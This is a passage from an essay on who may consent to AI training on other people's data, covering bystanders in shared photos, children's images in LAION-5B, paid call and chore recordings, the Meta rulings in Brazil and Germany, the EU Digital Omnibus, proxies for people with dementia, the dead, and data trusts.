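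Networks usually make users promise that they have any permission they need from other people. If the promise is false, the network may have a complaint against the woman, but the other parents still haven't agreed to anything. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about IXL's software when it held that a school's promise of authority could not make the school the parents' agent. A birthday party hostess has a weaker claim than a school to speak for other people's children.

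In the United States, a company may not need a bystander's permission. The country has no general federal privacy law, and COPPA covers only what an online service collects from the child herself. State laws fill part of the gap. In 2017, a federal judge in Illinois allowed Alejandro Monroy, who had never used the photo service Shutterfly, to pursue a claim that it had scanned his face in a picture somebody else uploaded. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of a web-scraped training set, found birth certificates and photographs of children. The auditors read Oregon's privacy law as requiring consent before anyone processes children's data. But the laws in Oregon and California exclude publicly available information, and a developer could argue that this includes anything on the open web.

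The GDPR protects everyone identifiable in the data, whoever supplied it. It usually doesn't apply to the woman's own sharing, because it excludes what people share for personal or household purposes, as the legal scholar Steinberg (2026) explains in *Beyond Sharenting*. The network can't use that exclusion, so it needs its own lawful ground for using the friends' data. The woman's click can't count as the friends' consent, which has to come from their own parents.

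The woman's post is partly defensible, though, because people talk about their lives by talking about other people. Few people think a mother needs five permissions to tell her sister about a party, and the same freedom justifies a good deal of posting. It is a poor justification for training a model on the picture, because training doesn't help her tell anyone about the party. The other parents know roughly who looks at party photographs, and they accepted that audience when they let their children pose. Few of them probably considered that a company might train a model on the picture.

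### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

Developers often ask neither the user nor the bystanders for consent. LAION, a German nonprofit, scraped most of the internet to build LAION-5B, a dataset of links to 5.85 billion images with their captions. Developers have used it to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photos of Brazilian children from at least ten states in the dataset. The next month, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photos, of children from every Australian state and territory.

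The researchers had reviewed fewer than 5,850 entries, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. They said each count was probably too low, which must be right. But the counts can't be scaled up to estimate a total, because that would require a random sample, and the researchers presumably searched where they expected to find Brazilian children.

The individual pictures are better evidence of how little control families had. In one, a two-year-old Brazilian girl touches her newborn sister's fingers, and the caption and embedded information gave both girls' names and the hospital's exact location. In another, two boys aged three and four hold paintbrushes in front of a mural in Perth. The caption gave their full names, ages and preschool, and Human Rights Watch found no information about them elsewhere online. Some photos came from relatives' blogs, and others came from schools or from photographers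 families had hired. One was a frame from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The uploader had marked the video "unlisted", so it did not appear in YouTube's search results.

YouTube's terms generally forbid harvesting images of faces, so whoever took that frame apparently broke them. But the teenagers in the video had no agreement with the scraper, so they could not enforce those terms, just as they would not be bound by a contract they had not accepted. Enforcement was up to YouTube.

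LAION confirmed that the photos were in its dataset and promised to remove them. It also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking such pictures off the internet, and called this the most effective protection. LAION has a point, because the dataset stores links, and deleting a photo prevents later downloads through them. But deletion doesn't affect copies that developers already have. It also works only if guardians know about the picture and control it, and the parents of a boy in a preschool's publicity photo may not know about the caption.

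Human Rights Watch says that models trained on LAION-5B can produce identical copies of training images, and LAION disputes that they reproduce personal data verbatim. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduces training images, but they recovered only about a hundred after trying 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated ones. A family snapshot of a child that appears only once in the data is probably at much lower risk.

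Human Rights Watch also has a more serious worry, that training on real children helps a model make realistic pictures of any child. At least 85 girls in six Brazilian states reported that classmates had used AI to turn their social media photos into sexual images. The classmates needed only a photo of the victim and a capable model, so a girl could be harmed even if her own picture was never in the dataset. Her parents' refusal to allow training on her photos would not have protected her, and another child's parents could not have consented to that harm on her behalf.

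In August 2024 LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of its dataset, mainly to remove links to suspected child sexual abuse material that the Stanford Internet Observatory had reported. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirmed that LAION had also removed the pictures Human Rights Watch had identified, which by then showed 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. The removal did not change models already trained on the older version. The researchers could check LAION's work because the dataset was public, but outsiders cannot check the big AI companies' datasets in the same way.

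Brazil passed a law on children's safety online in 2025, and Australia published a draft Children's Online Privacy Code in March 2026, with a final version due by the end of the year. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the Australian code to explicitly prohibit scraping children's photos for AI training. It says Australia's online safety regulator received more than 100 reports between January and March 2026 about anonymous accounts misusing pictures from schools' websites and social media pages, often with AI. The regulator responded by asking schools to reconsider how they share images, which is essentially the same as LAION's advice.

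### Parents who post for money

Unlike the woman at the party, who gained nothing from her post, some parents earn a living from theirs, which gives them a reason to ignore a child's reluctance. Steinberg describes a hypothetical seven-year-old, Mia, whose mother takes money from a lingerie company to post pictures of the girl modelling its nightwear. Mia's teacher calls the state's child abuse hotline, but a counsellor declines the report on the grounds that parents may share what they like about their children. Steinberg thinks a real hotline would probably do the same, since such posts rarely meet state definitions of abuse or neglect.

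Existing American laws mostly protect the child's earnings. California's Coogan Law does this for child performers, and Illinois was the first state to extend this protection to online video. Creators there must put part of their income in trust for a child who features in enough of their content, and a parent cannot waive the requirement. Federal child labour law generally doesn't apply when the parent sets the hours, and none of these laws lets a child refuse to be filmed.

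Steinberg makes four proposals:

- Child welfare agencies should help families first, and offer parents advice before anyone considers going to court.
- Experts and young people who grew up in their parents' posts should agree on standards that separate harmless sharing from exploitation.
- States should train child welfare investigators to recognise the difference.
- Legislators should amend child welfare laws so that courts can step in when sharing does serious harm and help has failed.

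She accepts that any such law would face strict scrutiny, the hardest test in US constitutional law, because parents have a fundamental right to direct their children's upbringing and posting is a form of speech.

A 2024 French law requires parents to protect their child's image together and to involve the child in decisions according to age and maturity. If the parents' posts seriously harm the child's dignity, a judge can give control of the child's image to someone else.

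The strongest objection to Steinberg's plan appears in one of her footnotes, which cites Dorothy Roberts's argument that the American child welfare system falls hardest on Black families and subjects them to constant surveillance. If investigators could also judge parents' posts, they might well use that power just as unevenly. Steinberg's emphasis on helping families first reduces that risk, but a mother who refuses the help would still face the same investigators.

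Her plan also covers only extreme cases. If a father sells a speech company 200 hours of his toddler's babbling, the recordings are not indecent and no court would treat him as neglectful. Steinberg mentions a rule that would suit this case better. In California, a parent's signature on an entertainment contract binds the child only if a court has approved the contract. If legislators applied that rule to training data, the developer would need a judge to find the deal fair before it could rely on the father's signature. They could also require the father to put the money in trust, which would remove much of his incentive to sell.

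### Selling phone calls and filming housework

In September 2025 an app called Neon Mobile rose to second place among social networking apps in Apple's US store. It paid people to let it record their phone calls and sold the recordings to AI companies. Users earned 30 cents a minute for calling each other and up to $30 a day for calling anyone else. Neon said it recorded only its own user's side of a call unless both people had the app.

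Recording only one side of a call protects the other person less than it seems to. A sentence such as "I'm so sorry about the biopsy, Karen" reveals something about Karen's health even though someone else is speaking. Within days of the app's rise, TechCrunch journalists found a security flaw that exposed users' phone numbers, recordings and transcripts, and Neon took the app offline. Users also had a reason to cheat, and some of the transcripts suggested that they had been making long calls to secretly record the people around them.

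US federal law lets one participant record a call without telling the other. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's agreement to record a confidential call. Legislators wrote these laws when the usual worry was secret recording, and did not design them to settle whether Karen's friend may sell the conversation as training data.

Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, reports for NPR that men and women across India are earning money by filming themselves doing chores so that developers can train household robots. A woman who films herself chopping onions in a shared kitchen is likely to also record her mother-in-law, a toddler, a neighbour at the door and an argument in the next room. She is paid for footage that includes other people, and her relatives may find it hard to object if the household depends on the money.

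From May 2027, India's data protection act will require companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before they process the data of anyone under 18. The woman could consent for her own toddler but not for the neighbour's daughter, and her mother-in-law would have to decide for herself.

The kitchen video is still easier to fix than the phone call. A robotics company wants to see hands, knives and onions, so it can blur faces and remove the sound with almost no loss, and it could make that a condition of payment. A company that trains speech models on conversations wants both speakers, because people interrupt, agree and hesitate in response to each other. When the bystander makes the data valuable, the buyer should have to ask for her consent and pay her too.

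### What it costs to ask everyone

The simplest rule would be to use a recording only if everyone in it agrees. As with the 25 families whose school wanted them all to accept an app, the chance of that shrinks as the group grows. For n people who each agree independently with probability p, it is

pⁿ

Take p = 0.95 again, which is generous. For a phone call between two people the chance is 0.95², or about 90%. For the grandmother and the four other families at the birthday party it is about 77%. For a class of 18 families, such as one that a team like the University of Washington's might have wanted to film, it is

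0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40

so six classes in ten would have to drop out. For a picture of 200 people at a school concert, the chance is about 1 in 29,000.

Requiring every family in a class to agree excludes many more families than refuse. In 100 classes of 18 there are 1,800 families, and on average 90 refuse. Only about 40 classes, with some 715 families, would agree unanimously, so those 90 refusals would exclude nearly 1,000 families who were happy to take part. For a class of 18 to have a 90% chance of unanimity, each family would have to be about 99.4% likely to agree.

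Families don't decide independently, however. Parents talk to each other, so objections tend to cluster where one parent has raised a concern. Suppose that in nine classes out of ten each family is 99% likely to agree, and that in the tenth, where a worried parent has spoken up, each is only 59% likely. The average is still 95%, but about 75% of classes now agree unanimously instead of 40%. For a given average, independence is therefore close to the worst case for the researcher.

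Unreturned forms lower the chance of unanimous agreement even more. If 90% of families return the form, 95% of those agree, and silence counts as no, each family has an 85.5% chance of saying yes. The chance that all 18 say yes is then about 6%. This is why researchers and companies are tempted to treat silence as agreement. The honest remedy is to follow up on the missing forms.

Requiring unanimity also lets any one family block the others, which may be unfair to a parent who wants her child's class to help build a better teaching tool. It is usually better to leave out the objector than the whole group. A teacher can seat the child away from the camera, and an editor can cut or blur her. This works badly if her friends would still recognise her, or if the model has to be trained on the whole class talking. The group could also let a vote or a trustee decide, but objectors would then have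 to accept a decision they opposed.

This arithmetic doesn't justify failing to ask when few people are involved. A caller can ask the other person in ten seconds, and on these assumptions, the other person will agree 95% of the time.

### Legitimate interests

A developer cannot ask everyone in 5.85 billion pictures for consent. The GDPR lets it avoid this problem by relying on legitimate interests instead. The developer must first identify a lawful interest, such as building a useful model. It must then show that it needs the personal data for that purpose and that no less intrusive method would work as well. The balancing test comes after these two steps.

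The company does this weighing itself, and regulators and courts check it afterwards, if at all. People may object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. It must also generally inform people whose data it got from someone else, unless that would take disproportionate effort. A network that holds a billion party photographs will claim this exception, so the parents of the four friends will have a right to object to a use of the photographs that they have never heard about.

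Even so, a company that relies on legitimate interests has to take bystanders' interests into account, at least on paper. If the network could rely on the woman's consent instead, it would not have to consider the other five people in the picture. How much their interests count in practice depends on how strictly regulators and judges interpret the test, and two disputes over Meta's training give some idea.

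### Brazil and Germany on Meta's training

In July 2024, three weeks after the first Human Rights Watch report, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training generative AI on Brazilians' posts, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it disobeyed. Meta had relied on legitimate interests, a legal ground that Brazilian law also recognises. The regulator doubted that this ground was adequate and found that Meta had told people too little and made it too hard to object. It also complained that Meta could collect children's photos and posts without proper safeguards.

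Brazil's regulator lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps and to offer a simpler objection form that people without an account could also use. Meta would also leave out the accounts of under-18s until the regulator reached a final view. Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch had told Fortune (2024) that Brazilian law forbids anyone to process children's data without a guardian's consent. But in 2023 the regulator said that companies may use other legal grounds for children's data as long as the child's best interests prevail.

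In Germany, a consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult users in Europe. The court refused in May 2025, a few days before the training began. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective, less intrusive way to pursue it. It also gave weight to Meta's safeguards, which let users object or make their posts private and limited training to material that search engines could already find. The judges recognised that adults' posts contain information about third parties and minors, but decided that Meta's interest outweighed the interests of those people. For sensitive information about third parties, such as their health, they held that the GDPR's usual prohibition would apply only once the person asked Meta to remove it. These were interim proceedings, so the ruling did not settle the question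 permanently.

The safeguards in both countries mostly help people with accounts. A 15-year-old's own posts stay out of the training data, but a six-year-old has no account, and his picture can go in through someone else's account. The grandmother can use an objection form in Brazil if she knows that the photo exists and that Meta trains on such photos. The Cologne judges relied heavily on users' ability to make posts private, which the woman can do but her guests cannot.

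Meta could do more for children by using software to detect pictures that appear to show them and leaving those pictures out, without identifying any child. The detector would make mistakes, and the model would get worse at drawing scenes that often include children, such as birthday parties, though Human Rights Watch would presumably see that as an advantage.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that it said would save businesses and public bodies €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). One new article would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The member states agreed their own version, now numbered Article 88bis, on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

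Many companies already train on this basis, so the change would mainly remove doubt about whether they may. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the balancing test would stay, because it is part of the ground itself, and that the right to object would apply whatever ground a company used. Sensitive data, such as a hospital photo of a newborn, could be in a training set only incidentally. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

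The Commission's draft would have given people, including bystanders, an unconditional right to object. The member states refer only to the existing right, which requires a reason based on the person's own situation. When a draft of the member states' text leaked in September, ETUCE, Europe's federation of teachers' unions, protested in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that they had also dropped the Commission's protections for children, transparency and keeping data to a minimum. The unions acknowledged that the ordinary balancing test still mentions children, but feared that a law naming AI development as a legitimate interest would create a presumption in its favour, and that companies would then win that test almost every time.

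Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner who founded noyb, goes further, calling the text a "digital expropriation of Europeans" in noyb's *AI* (2026). The group argues that companies' interests would prevail automatically, even over people who have never been their customers and for data from decades ago. "Automatically" overstates it, because a company would still have to balance the interests, and a court could find that it had done so badly. But noyb is right about the article's scope, which would include the grandmother and a photo from 2009. The unions' version of the objection is more convincing, since the Cologne court had already accepted Meta's balancing of interests without any such article.

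Another change might matter as much to bystanders. The member states kept the definition of personal data but added a rule on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces names and other direct identifiers. Such data would not count as personal for a third party who could not identify the people in it. If a messaging company sold pseudonymised chats to a developer who could not identify the speakers, the developer might not have to do any balancing.

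Accounts of Germany's vote differ. noyb says that Germany supported the text, while *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that it voted against it with Austria and Estonia. Both could be true if Germany favoured the AI article but opposed the package. Germany's published complaints were about cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote was hardly meant to protect people who appear in other people's photographs.

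The text is the member states' opening position for negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission, not law. The Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, but its political groups were still far apart in October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. If the Parliament restored the Commission's unconditional right to object, the parents of the four friends would no longer have to give Meta a reason, but they would still have to find out about the picture.

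## Who decides for adults who have lost capacity, and for the dead?

If the grandmother in the party photograph later developed advanced dementia, nobody could ask her about the picture. But unlike a newborn, she would have past opinions that her family might remember or she might have written down. Most rules about who may speak for people in her position come from medical research, and they only partly cover AI training.

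### Representatives in the United States

Federal research rules let a "legally authorized representative" consent for an adult who cannot. The eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* defines this as a person or body with legal authority to agree to the study's procedures on the adult's behalf. That authority usually comes from state law. In 2009 SACHRP, a committee that advises the Secretary of Health and Human Services, reported in its *Recommendations Regarding Research Involving Individuals with Impaired Decision-making* that most states' laws did not address the subject. Where no state law applies, the current rules let a hospital accept consent from whoever its own policy allows to make ordinary treatment decisions, often a spouse or an adult child.

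*Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, a guide for investigators, warns that surrogates' names are often hard to find in electronic medical records. It also notes that someone who cannot weigh up a study may still be able to choose who should decide for her.

SACHRP considered a representative's consent "not fully equivalent" to the person's own. It wanted review boards to ask whether researchers could study people with capacity instead, and it said that easy recruitment should never be the only reason for including people without it. These were only recommendations. The federal rules have four risk categories for research on children but no equivalent for adults, so they set no special limit on the risk that a daughter may accept for her father.

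### Advice instead of consent in England

In England and Wales, relatives cannot consent to most research on an adult who lacks capacity. Drug trials have separate rules. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the researcher must find a "consultee", someone who cares for the person or takes an interest in her welfare without being paid for it, and ask what she would have wanted. If there is no such consultee, the researcher nominates someone unconnected with the project. The consultee gives advice, and the researcher remains responsible for the decision. But if the consultee thinks the person would have declined, the researcher must leave her out.

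An ethics committee must authorize the study, and may do so only if the study concerns the condition that impairs the person's mind, or its treatment. Researchers must also have good reason to think that a study limited to people with capacity would be less effective. If the study offers the person no benefit, it must seek knowledge about the same or a similar condition, carry negligible risk, and not interfere significantly with her freedom or privacy. Once the study begins, researchers must stop anything she appears to resist, unless it protects her from harm or pain.

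These conditions would rule out research on the commercial voice assistant from the earlier example, in which a company wanted old recordings of a woman with dementia. A general voice assistant has nothing to do with her illness, so a committee could not approve the research whatever her son said. But the committee would only be involved if the company was doing research that needed consent. According to the Health Research Authority's guidance, *Mental Capacity Act*, the rules apply to such research in any setting, including a private company. They do not apply to projects that aren't research, or to research on data that does not identify anyone. A company that is simply building a product, or that removes the identifying details first, has no duty to look for a consultee.

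US research rules apply only where the federal government is involved, so they too leave out most commercial training. In both countries, a university study of dementia must meet stricter conditions than a company that wants the same voices for a product unrelated to the disease. General privacy law still applies to the company, but in Europe the company may be able to rely on legitimate interests, which would not require a proxy's agreement.

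### Guardians in India

India's approach is almost the reverse. Under Section 9 of the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, anyone who processes the personal data of a person with a disability who has a lawful guardian must first get the guardian's verifiable consent. This includes companies training commercial models. But the act exempts research that meets official standards, as long as nobody uses the data to make a decision about that person.

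The company will have to check that a court, a designated authority or a local committee appointed the guardian, according to the DPDP Wiki's *Rule 11 of The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*. The rule takes effect in May 2027 and covers only people who cannot make legally binding decisions even with adequate support. ThePrint criticised an earlier draft for including physical impairments, since a physical disability does not by itself prevent someone from making decisions. The final rule still mentions them, but the support requirement should exclude most of the people ThePrint was worried about. In October 2026 the Indian government issued an order to clarify the consent requirements, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India*.

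Many people who look after a parent with dementia have probably never asked a court to appoint them. A son in that position could not consent for his mother under Section 9, however well he knew her. She could not give valid consent herself, so the company would have to leave her data out unless an exception applied.

The act also lets people nominate someone to exercise their data rights after death or incapacity, according to lawx.in's *Section 14 of The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*. A nominee could probably withdraw the woman's consent, because the act calls withdrawal a right. It is less clear whether a nominee could agree to a new use, because the act does not call giving consent a right.

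### Advance research directives

In an advance research directive, people who still have capacity state what research they would accept if they lost it. Few people write one. *Perspectives on advance research directives from individuals with mild cognitive impairment* (Gieselmann, Gather and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of adult inpatients at the NIH's research hospital. Only 11% had completed a directive, although nearly half were open to minimal-risk research that would not benefit them.

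People seem to lack research directives mainly because they are unfamiliar with them, not because they are reluctant to think about incapacity. *Advance directives and power of attorney for health care in the oldest-old*, a German study, found that 69 of 102 very old people with dementia had a directive about medical treatment. But when Gieselmann and colleagues interviewed seven people with mild cognitive impairment and six relatives of people with it, none had heard of a research directive. In a Canadian trial, 80% of the older people encouraged to record their preferences completed a directive.

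Suppose researchers wanted speech from 78 people with dementia, the number in one widely used dataset, and could record only people with a directive. At the 11% rate they would have to approach about 700 people, and at the 80% rate about 100, even if every directive allowed recording.

Germany already requires an advance directive for drug research that offers no benefit to a participant who lacks capacity, but that rule does not cover speech recordings. In England, a directive is evidence of a person's wishes but does not count as consent, because consent to being studied generally lapses when capacity does. The HRA has a different rule for material that researchers already hold. If a woman with capacity agreed to broad future research on her recordings, that consent can remain valid after she loses capacity. Her advance agreement is not enough for new recordings made after that point.

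Directives may also have less effect than their supporters hope. In one trial with 149 pairs of people with dementia and their proxies, directives did not significantly change how many enrolled or how comfortable the proxies felt. The proxies might have made much the same decisions without them. A directive would probably be more useful for AI training, because few families have discussed it. It would need to address medical models, commercial products and imitations of the person's voice separately.

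### Dworkin and Dresser

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a directive should still bind someone whose personality and wishes have changed. He distinguished experiential interests, which concern having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life as a whole is going as one thinks it should. His best-known example was Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin thought that if she had signed a document years before refusing treatment for any other serious illness she developed, doctors should follow it. Margo could no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so her earlier view was the only one there was, and ignoring it would damage interests she still had even though she had forgotten them.

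Rebecca Dresser, whose doubts about advance instructions came up in the pneumonia case, replied that many people take things as they come and change their minds, rather than seeing their lives as a story with a theme to protect. People who write directives also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and they cannot revise the document once they find out. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between them, arguing that many people with dementia can still value things, rather than just enjoy them, even if they need help to act on their values. In her view, families should look for those values before turning to an old document.

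Gieselmann and colleagues' interviewees were divided too. One woman with mild cognitive impairment did not want to commit to something she might later be unable to stand by. A man said he trusted his wife's judgment more than a document he might have written ten years earlier, when he was "a completely different person".

The conflict is easier to avoid with data than with medical treatment. Suppose a woman once wrote that nobody should ever record her. She now has dementia and loves chatting to a voice companion whose maker trains models on customers' conversations. Dworkin's argument supports taking the device away, and Dresser's supports letting her keep it. If the company lets her family switch off storage and training, she can keep the device and they can respect most of what she wrote. If it refuses, her daily pleasure probably matters more than her old objection, but the company would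 be to blame for forcing the choice.

English law partly avoids the dispute as well, because either a past or a present objection can prevent the research. Researchers must respect an earlier refusal that they know about, and they must stop if the person resists now. This works for refusals because leaving someone out of a study rarely harms them. It does not settle whether earlier consent is enough when the person now has no opinion.

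### Recordings of people with dementia

Speech recordings are a good test of these rules because researchers keep reusing them long after the speakers can no longer change their minds. Between 1983 and 1988, the University of Pittsburgh's Alzheimer's research programme recorded people describing the "Cookie Theft" picture, a kitchen scene used in language tests. The recordings are now in DementiaBank, an online archive for researchers. According to *Beyond surface form* (2025), everyone who took part gave written consent. A subset called ADReSS contains 156 speakers, half of them with Alzheimer's, and researchers use it to develop models that detect the disease from speech.

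Participants in the 1980s agreed to take part in dementia research, but nobody could have described today's models to them. Still, detecting Alzheimer's is close to the original programme's purpose, and people with the disease stand to gain from it. A son could reasonably presume that his mother would have agreed to that use of her data.

Later researchers have relied on the original consent. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LSEAD*, a study of early screening, described the ADReSS data as "fully de-identified" and said that they needed no further ethical approval. *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026), which added labels for the speakers' emotions, reported that a review board had exempted the work, but acknowledged that speech recordings are "inherently identifiable" and that people with Alzheimer's cannot review or contest the labels. These two descriptions of much the same material conflict,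 and the second is more convincing for sound files, since a daughter would recognise her father's voice without a name attached. A transcript of him describing a kitchen is much less likely to identify him.

Most of these speakers can also no longer use their right to withdraw. Someone who was 70 in 1985 would be 111 now, so nearly all of them must have died, many without hearing that anyone was training AI on their voices.

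Newer collections show what consent researchers can ask for. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), from several German clinics, obtained written consent from each participant or a legal representative. The researchers explained the study's aims, what they would record and the right to withdraw. Anyone who wants the data must sign a licence agreement. In Britain, *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) used recordings from people who had agreed to research use. The team did not publish the recordings but shared a subset from people whose consent covered sharing. When researchers ask about sharing separately, a relative can agree to one study without also agreeing to give the recording to other laboratories that ask for it.

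People whose data comes from medical notes get much less say. For *Dementia-R1* (2026), a language model that predicts how dementia will progress, a review board waived consent because the medical records were de-identified. As with children's scans, whether anyone asks for consent depends more on how researchers obtain the data than on how private it is. A doctor's notes may describe incontinence, family quarrels and suspicions of theft, which most people would be less willing to share than a description of a kitchen.

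The speakers' consent also cannot cover the model's effects on other people. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of how audio models judge cognitive impairment, warns that its methods could be misused to make unsupported inferences about someone's health. For example, an insurer could run a detector on customers' phone calls.

### What the law leaves to the dead and their heirs

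The GDPR does not apply to the dead, but Recital 27 of its preamble lets each member state make its own rules. European privacy law mainly protects living people's control over their own lives, and countries differ on whether that protection should continue after death and on what heirs inherit. Denmark applies data protection law for ten years after death. France lets people leave instructions about their data, and Spain lets relatives and heirs ask for its deletion unless the dead person forbade this. In a country without such rules, a developer may need no legal ground to train on a dead person's letters, except for what they reveal about living people.

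In the United States, the federal research rules define a human subject as a living individual, so a study that uses only dead people's records needs no consent under them. HIPAA protects medical records for 50 years after death and gives control over disclosures to the executor or whoever else is legally responsible for the estate. But a hospital may release the records to researchers without that person's permission if the researchers state that they need them solely for research on people who have died. So a widow who could have refused on her husband's behalf while he was ill may have no say after he dies. In England, a doctor's duty of confidentiality continues after the patient's death, and an executor can apply to see the records, but this right does not let the executor decide who else may use them.

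Laws on likenesses mostly protect the famous. California gives heirs control over commercial uses of a dead person's voice and image for 70 years, but only if the voice or image had commercial value when the person died. In Germany, publishers need the consent of close relatives to publish a picture of someone who died within the past ten years, famous or not. Both laws concern publishing or selling a recognisable person's likeness. A company that trained a speech recogniser on the Pittsburgh voices, without imitating any of them, would probably not break either law.

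### Donating data after death

Jenny Krutzinna, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi proposed in 2019 that people should be able to donate their medical records after death, much as they can donate their organs or bodies. They gave ten arguments for encouraging this and identified two main risks: harm to other people and a lack of control over how the data is used. They rejected the view that researchers should use the records without consent, and drafted an ethical code for voluntary donation.

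The proposal would solve much of the problem for people who plan ahead, because the donor decides while she has capacity and no proxy is needed. It also reduces one of the usual risks of sharing medical data, since employers cannot discriminate against a donor who has died. The comparison with organs is weaker in other ways. A hospital can copy a record indefinitely and developers can use it to build almost anything, whereas a kidney can be transplanted only once, for a purpose that everyone understands. A donation form would therefore need to name its purposes, as a living patient's would. Relying on volunteers may also make the data less representative, as it would with children's records.

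Organ donation offers a sensible rule for people who leave no instructions about their data. In most US states, relatives cannot cancel a donation that an adult recorded before death or make one that she refused. They may decide only if she left no decision. Surgeons must transplant a kidney within a day or two, but records can wait, so a hospital has no excuse for asking a family for the data on the day of a death.

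### Whether the dead can be wronged

All these rules assume that it matters what happens to a dead person's data. Epicurus gave the classic reason to doubt this when he argued that the dead no longer exist and so cannot suffer anything. Joel Feinberg and George Pitcher replied that an event can harm someone who never experiences it. If a woman's friends secretly ridicule her for years, her life goes worse in one respect, even if she dies believing that they admired her. Similarly, a son who breaks a promise to his mother after her death defeats something she wanted while she was alive. On Pitcher's account, the person harmed is the mother as she was when alive, so his view does not require a corpse to have interests.

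Critics find it odd that an event today could harm someone who has already died. Pitcher answered that the later event does not change the past, but makes it true that the person was going to be let down all along. The practical case for keeping promises to the dead does not depend on this argument. Living people need to trust that a hospital will honour what it told them, and fewer would take part in dementia research if their agreement lapsed once they could no longer complain. This reasoning supports respecting what a person said, but helps much less with a man who never thought about the subject. Using his anonymous scan to train a cancer detector probably wrongs nobody, while making a chatbot that speaks in his voice might, because most people would expect to be asked.

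Relatives also have their own interests, which are easiest to see in genetic data. Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman, died of cervical cancer in 1951. Doctors had taken her cells without asking her, and laboratories still grow them. In 2013, scientists published the genome of those cells without consulting her family, although it could reveal health risks that her descendants had inherited. The NIH then agreed with the family to put the data under controlled access, with two family members on the group that reviews requests. This gave the family a say in decisions about the data but no individual veto.

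The Lacks family's claim rested partly on information about themselves, and relatives should have the most weight where the data is also about them, as with a genome or a letter about a family quarrel. They also have a strong claim against a product that imitates the dead person, because they would have to hear it. Otherwise, their role is mainly to report what the person wanted. If a man left a clear instruction to donate his scans, his daughter's dislike of AI companies does not justify overriding it. If he left no instruction, she could refuse for him, but a company that wanted his private messages should not treat her signature as enough, especially if it is paying her.

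## Could a trustee or an assembly decide for a whole group?

A parent or a son decides for one person, but data seldom concerns only one person. A girl's genome reveals part of her brother's, and a recording of her reading group contains other children's voices. Some lawyers and computer scientists therefore want a single body to decide for everyone in the data. This body could be a group of trustees with a legal duty to those people, or members of the public chosen by lot.

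### What a group can bargain for

The other reason to decide together is bargaining power. If a model's error rate again equals one divided by the square root of the number of recordings, a developer with 10,000 recordings of children reading aloud hardly notices when one family refuses. If 2,500 families refuse together, the developer gives up an improvement of

1/√10,000 − 1/√12,500 ≈ 0.00106

or about one mistake in every 950 uses. That might persuade it to negotiate over what it builds and how long it keeps the recordings. But if the developer already had a million recordings, the same 2,500 would prevent only one mistake in about 800,000 uses. Families can bargain mainly when their data is scarce, as it is for a rare disease or a language with few speakers.

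A group can also use rights that individuals neglect. Delacroix and Lawrence's 2019 paper *Bottom-up data Trusts* cites a study of how European organisations replied to people who asked to see their own data. Some large organisations said nobody had ever asked them before, although the right to ask was more than fifteen years old.

### How a bottom-up data trust would work

Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, propose that people pool their data rights in a legal trust. Under the GDPR, these include the rights to see the data a company holds, to move it elsewhere and, in some cases, to have it erased. A legal report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, had argued that data is not property and therefore cannot be held in trust. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trust can hold a right. English trustees already hold bank balances,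 which are only rights to be paid by the bank.

The people the data describes would normally be both the trust's settlors, who set it up and agree its terms, and its beneficiaries. They would choose among many trusts. One might offer health records freely to researchers, while another might try to earn its members as much money as possible.

The trustees would then negotiate with companies and exercise the members' rights according to those terms. They would owe the members undivided loyalty, so they could take a salary but not profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If a member sued, the trustees would have to prove they had acted properly, and a court could intervene.

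This duty rules out the company that collects the data. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin has suggested treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" with limited duties to their users. Delacroix and Lawrence object that a company cannot be loyal to its users while trying to earn its shareholders as much as it can from their data. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes.

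Trustees could refuse a developer by withholding the data or, if it already had a copy, by demanding erasure. The power to demand erasure is weak because a company may sometimes refuse by citing its own overriding legitimate interests. The right to move data to another company applies only if the first company relied on consent or a contract. Delacroix and Lawrence thought that the GDPR let people appoint a non-profit to complain for them, but not to exercise their rights of access, portability and erasure. If so, legislators would have to change the law before trustees could exercise those rights on people's behalf.

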